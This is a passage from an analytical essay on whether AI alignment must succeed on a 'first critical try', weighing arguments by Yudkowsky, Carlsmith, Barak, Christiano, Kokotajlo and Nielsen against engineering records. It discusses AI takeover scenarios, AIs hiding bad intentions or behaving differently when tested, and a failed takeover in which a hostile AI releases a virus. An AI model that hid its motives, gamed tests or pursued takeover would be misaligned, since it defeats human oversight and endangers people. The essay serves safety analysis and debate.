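These premises explain why a failure would be disastrous and hard to foresee, but they don't establish how likely it is. Carlsmith (2024) illustrates this in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* with the example of sipping from a new bottle of water. The sip is a critical try, because the water could contain a deadly poison and the drinker couldn't learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about it, because poison is so unlikely.

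People have also done very difficult things right the first time. Carlsmith's example is the Moon landing, and he thinks such successes generally come from learning enough in similar settings where less is at stake. The Apollo programme fits this well, since NASA approached the landing in stages. So for Carlsmith, much of the worry about AI is that people won't learn enough from weaker systems, which is a separate claim from saying they get only one try.

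He also asks whether a critical try has to happen. He ties it to the moment when an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning roughly that it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. People could aim to keep any single AI from reaching that position by spreading power widely and improving their defences. Stopping a group of AIs from reaching it together would be harder, because people would probably need some powerful AIs to guard against others.

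If many of the AIs grabbed power within a few days, people might not recover in time, even if the AIs hadn't conspired. A war, for example, might give them all an opening at once. People would have a better chance of containing each incident before the next if the incidents came six months apart.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak objected in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss accidents in reactors and spacecraft, but not the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that came back. His criticism of their examples is fair, since most of NASA's Mars probes worked and most prototype reactors never melted fuel.

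Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require most probes to fail, though. *A Closer Look at Before and After* grants that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try when they understand their work well. *Irretrievability* attributes much of their success to choosing feasible projects. An aerospace engineer would refuse to build a contagious virus that stops people ageing, because science has no good theory of what the finished virus would look like. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence has the same problem, so he would expect its builders to do much worse than NASA. Whether he is right depends on how well people understand AI, which rocket failure rates don't measure.

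### How much earlier AI can teach

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thought Yudkowsky often went from that to a much stronger claim, that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Readers of *Irretrievability* returned to this criticism in the comments.

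Yudkowsky denies holding the stronger view. France learned from the First World War and NASA from earlier probes, but he thinks neither learned enough. Some of France's lessons did harm because they left its generals confident in false beliefs.

The alignment researcher Sam Marks replied that this didn't change his mind. He expects the risk at each level of capability to depend heavily on what people do with weaker AIs first, including safety research and strengthening the world's defences. He agreed with another commenter, Ryan, that both sides accept there will be critical tries, and that they disagree about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still apply. Ryan added that the essay offers no way to determine how much.

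Very small satellites are a modest example of such learning. Jackson Wagner, a former aerospace engineer, wrote in the same discussion that about half of the early ones, up to around 2009, never made contact or went silent within days. The failure rate later fell to about 20%. He credits this partly to companies that launched many copies, and partly to newcomers being able to buy parts that had already flown. A university's first satellite could therefore benefit from other people's attempts. But the later satellites went to much the same environment as the earlier ones, and Yudkowsky's argument is about a change of environment.

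Barak expects a lot of the learning to carry over, because AI has improved gradually. He imagines a series of Bobs, rather than one, working as interns, then as managers, and perhaps later as mayors. If some had bad intentions, he would expect increasingly large failures along the way, because an AI that still made mistakes at its other tasks would be unlikely to hide its motives perfectly. People might explain those failures away and end up with a very bad outcome, but only after missing many chances to prevent it, rather than one.

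Two other researchers take a similar view in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. Garriga-Alonso argues that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because new models need so much capital that none will gain a decisive advantage.

Yudkowsky replied to Barak that gradual progress doesn't remove the gap between a failure people can learn from and one that "kills the observer". The German army also crossed the border one battalion at a time, and France still had no time to redesign its defences. Another participant in that exchange described how gradual progress could mislead. If AIs above a certain level of capability can reliably hide bad intentions, and takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level, researchers could study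 only the clumsy schemers, which may differ from the skilled ones in the respect that matters.

Experience with weaker AIs is most useful if bad motives grow visibly, and least useful if they appear, or become dangerous, only past some threshold. Fermi's team could approach criticality safely because the growing neutron count gave early warning. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay gave an example of the opposite situation. If physicists feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, they wouldn't learn much from exploding one with a tenth of the yield, because the smaller bomb might fall short of the threshold.

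AI also differs from rockets in that it may recognise when it is being tested. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asks readers to imagine a space capsule with a setting that is always 1 in tests and 0 only when astronauts are aboard. The setting affects many other calculations, and nobody can read the code. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with a similar problem. Their software detected official emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only then. Researchers exposed this by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. An equivalent test of an AI that might take over would mean putting it in a situation where it could.

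In the launch records, new versions of existing rockets have failed less often on their first flights than new designs. If each AI model closely resembles the last, AI developers' failure rate may be closer to the rate for new versions. But the shuttle that broke up in 1986 was a familiar design launched on an unusually cold morning. Similarly, an AI that had behaved well for years would be in untested conditions when it first had the power to take over.

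### How a superhuman designer could do better

If the builders succeed and their AI is disposed to help, it should at least avoid clerical slips, such as the wrong units that caused the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter. It could check every variable in guidance software like Ariane 5's against the planned trajectory, and read every old report that mentions a troublesome impurity. These errors are common, so avoiding them would make a large difference.

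Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page on the book's website, arguing that better thinking can often replace a test because earlier observations already contain the answer. For example, before astronomers first checked general relativity against new data during the 1919 eclipse, careful thinkers could tell that it was probably right because it explained evidence such as the drift in Mercury's orbit. They add that a fast, capable designer could also find quicker tests, run many of them in parallel, and interpret results too complicated for people.

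It could also build something that works whichever of its guesses is correct. The page's example is the GPS satellites, which had one clock setting that used Einstein's theory and another that didn't. Engineers similarly prepared the Huygens probe to land on either liquid or solid ground.

Mercury's orbit thus appears on both sides of the argument. In the story of the interstellar parcel, human scientists would be tempted to ignore the drift in the orbit as a minor anomaly, while a better reasoner would treat it as evidence for a new theory. The two uses are consistent, and they suggest that a superhuman designer would cope better with untested regimes whenever the existing data contain a clue. But a clue may fit several explanations. Many nineteenth-century astronomers attributed Mercury's drift to an undiscovered planet, which was sensible because the same reasoning had led them to Neptune.

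A wise designer would also turn down some projects. Yudkowsky treats this as the most basic skill in dangerous kinds of engineering. In the comments on *Irretrievability*, he says the AI geniuses in a data centre might be unable to align their successors. He would still count it as a victory if they could keep the world stable and recognise that they weren't ready for the next step.

But refusing projects only helps if the designer has the final say. Kokotajlo reports that in several war games run by his group, the AI Futures Project, slightly superhuman AIs warned their companies' chief executives that they couldn't reliably align the next generation. The executives told them to carry on because competitors were catching up. These events were invented, but engineers at Quebec and on the Hubble project had also raised concerns that didn't stop the work.

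### What better reasoning can't supply

A superhuman designer would still need facts that nobody has collected. Understanding AI gives the example of a million AIs that think a hundred times faster than people. They could design a rocket much faster than a human team, but somebody would still have to build and test it, and AI could speed up that work only to a limited extent. Some facts, such as how the rock at Snøhvit would behave, come only from years of operation.

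Yudkowsky and Soares accept that waiting for results would slow even a brilliant civilisation. Their analogy is a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast. Their point is about speed, but the wait also affects reliability. If design takes a day and a proper test takes a year, the customer will be strongly tempted to skip the test. The aviation-fuel company gave in to a milder version of this temptation when it skipped a pilot plant to save time.

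Some dangers may also stay hidden until someone stumbles on them. Nielsen (2026) uses Castle Bravo in *Which Future?* to show how outstanding scientists can miss a deadly possibility in nature. In 1946, physicists had also investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it couldn't. Very capable people made both judgments, and luckily the one they got wrong was the less important. But Castle Bravo is only partial evidence for claim B, because an affordable test could have revealed the error if someone had known to run it.

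Nielsen worries that superintelligence would uncover unknown dangers ten or a hundred times faster than people have. Society often defends itself against such dangers through new rules and institutions, which change slowly. His concern applies even if the AI has no bad goals, because a deep understanding of biology helps people make both medicines and weapons.

Great skill in one area may not extend to another. *The bullseye framework*, an essay that argues against predictions of AI doom, predicts that training will remove the flaws that hurt an AI's performance at its main task and leave others in place. Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories, for example, never hurt his chess. A designer trained on thousands of ordinary bridges might have a blind spot that mattered only on a bridge unlike any of them. An AI with broader training would have fewer such blind spots, but by definition nobody has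 training data for a truly new regime.

People would probably also give a better designer harder projects, as chip companies have done with better tools. Moisseiff likewise used an improved theory to design a lighter deck for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

### How much failure might remain

A simple calculation shows how these considerations combine. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Let F be the share of first attempts that fail with human designers, s the share of those failures that a designer could prevent from available information, and c the share of preventable failures that the new designer catches. The share that still fails is

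F × (1 − s × c)

Suppose s is 70%, c is 90% and F is 45%, as it was for the first flights of new rockets since 2010. The result is 0.45 × (1 − 0.63), or about 17%.

Of 100 first attempts, 45 would have failed. About 28 of those now succeed, roughly 3 fail because the designer misses something it could have known, and between 13 and 14 fail because the necessary information wasn't available. Making the designer perfect (c = 100%) would lower the failure rate only from 17% to 13.5%. Once a designer is this good, collecting more information helps more than improving its reasoning further.

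The answer depends heavily on s, which nobody has measured. In the thirteen cases sorted earlier, the team already had the answer on file in five, and an affordable test would have revealed it in another five. A value of 70% therefore assumes that the designer can get most of the affordable tests done. The table shows what happens under other assumptions, with c kept at 90%:

| Assumption | Human failure rate | Preventable share | Failure rate left |
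|---|---|---|---|
| Most affordable tests get done | 45% | 70% | 17% |
| Designer has only what is on file | 45% | 40% | 29% |
| Project suits an experienced team | 20% | 70% | 7% |
| Project is far harder | 90% | 50% | 50% |

The 7% may be too optimistic, because experienced teams have already eliminated many of the easy mistakes, so a smaller share of their remaining failures would be preventable. Harder projects could also cancel the gain, as the last row shows. If people gave the designer projects at which human teams would fail nine times in ten, and half of those failures came from missing information, it would fail about as often as rocket builders do now. That would still be a great achievement, but such a failure rate would be unsafe for a project that allows no second try.

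Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* suggests a way to replace some of this guesswork, which is to choose a specific technology, state exactly what the AI can do, and then estimate the time or resources needed. Someone could use the same approach to list the measurements a design requires that nobody has yet made, which would give at least a rough value for s.

### Many first attempts

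Even a low risk of failure adds up over repeated attempts, just as it does over the many parts of a rocket. Suppose a superhuman designer makes 20 independent first attempts, each with a 5% risk of failure. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To keep that chance below 5%, each attempt would need a risk of about 0.26% or less.

The calculation matters only if a single failure is beyond repair, as Nielsen fears might be true of some new technologies. Ordinary projects can tolerate occasional failures, and a company that launched 20 new rockets and lost one would have an outstanding record.

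Kokotajlo applies similar reasoning to claim A. He expects each generation of AI to help build the next, so people, and later the AIs themselves, would face several critical tries. If a single try were the only problem, he would put humanity's chance of success at about two-thirds. With two independent tries at those odds, the chance of at least one failure would be 56%. He also considers poor understanding, secrecy and, above all, competition between companies, and puts the chance of failure under the companies' current plans at 80% or 90%. His overall estimate of disaster is lower because governments might step in. These are one forecaster's judgements, and the engineering records can't confirm them.

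The risk for the whole series depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If all 20 attempts rely on a single theory that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and nothing else can go wrong, the risk is 5%, not 64%. The designer could also learn from each success and reduce the risk of the next attempt. Kokotajlo also expects the series to end, because he thinks a sufficiently capable AI would eventually find an alignment method that works for all its successors.

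### If the AI's own plans can fail

If claim B is true of a helpful AI, it should also be true of a hostile one. Nobody has taken over the world with an AI's abilities, so the first attempt would be in an untested regime. The title of *Contra EY*, a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, raises the question of whether an AI could destroy humanity without trial and error. A reader of *Irretrievability* similarly asked its supporters whether, if first attempts are so hard, the first attempted takeover would probably fail.

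One commenter answered that the difference in intelligence would be too great for that, as when an adult plays a single game of chess against a baby. Another replied that chess is a poor comparison, because a chess player can work out everything in advance, whereas human society reacts in ways that nobody can predict well. The second commenter added that the first AI to try might be only somewhat more capable than people and would have no experimental data. This reply seems right for an early AI but less convincing for one with a very large lead.

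A failed takeover could give people the practice attempt that Yudkowsky says they lack. But an AI that hid its early failures might get several tries, while people would get none after a serious defeat. Small, harmless failures could also falsely reassure companies, which might fix them as ordinary security breaches while later AIs learned from the same incidents. And people could lose even if the AI's first attempt failed. For example, it might release a deadly virus and then be unable to keep its own power stations running.
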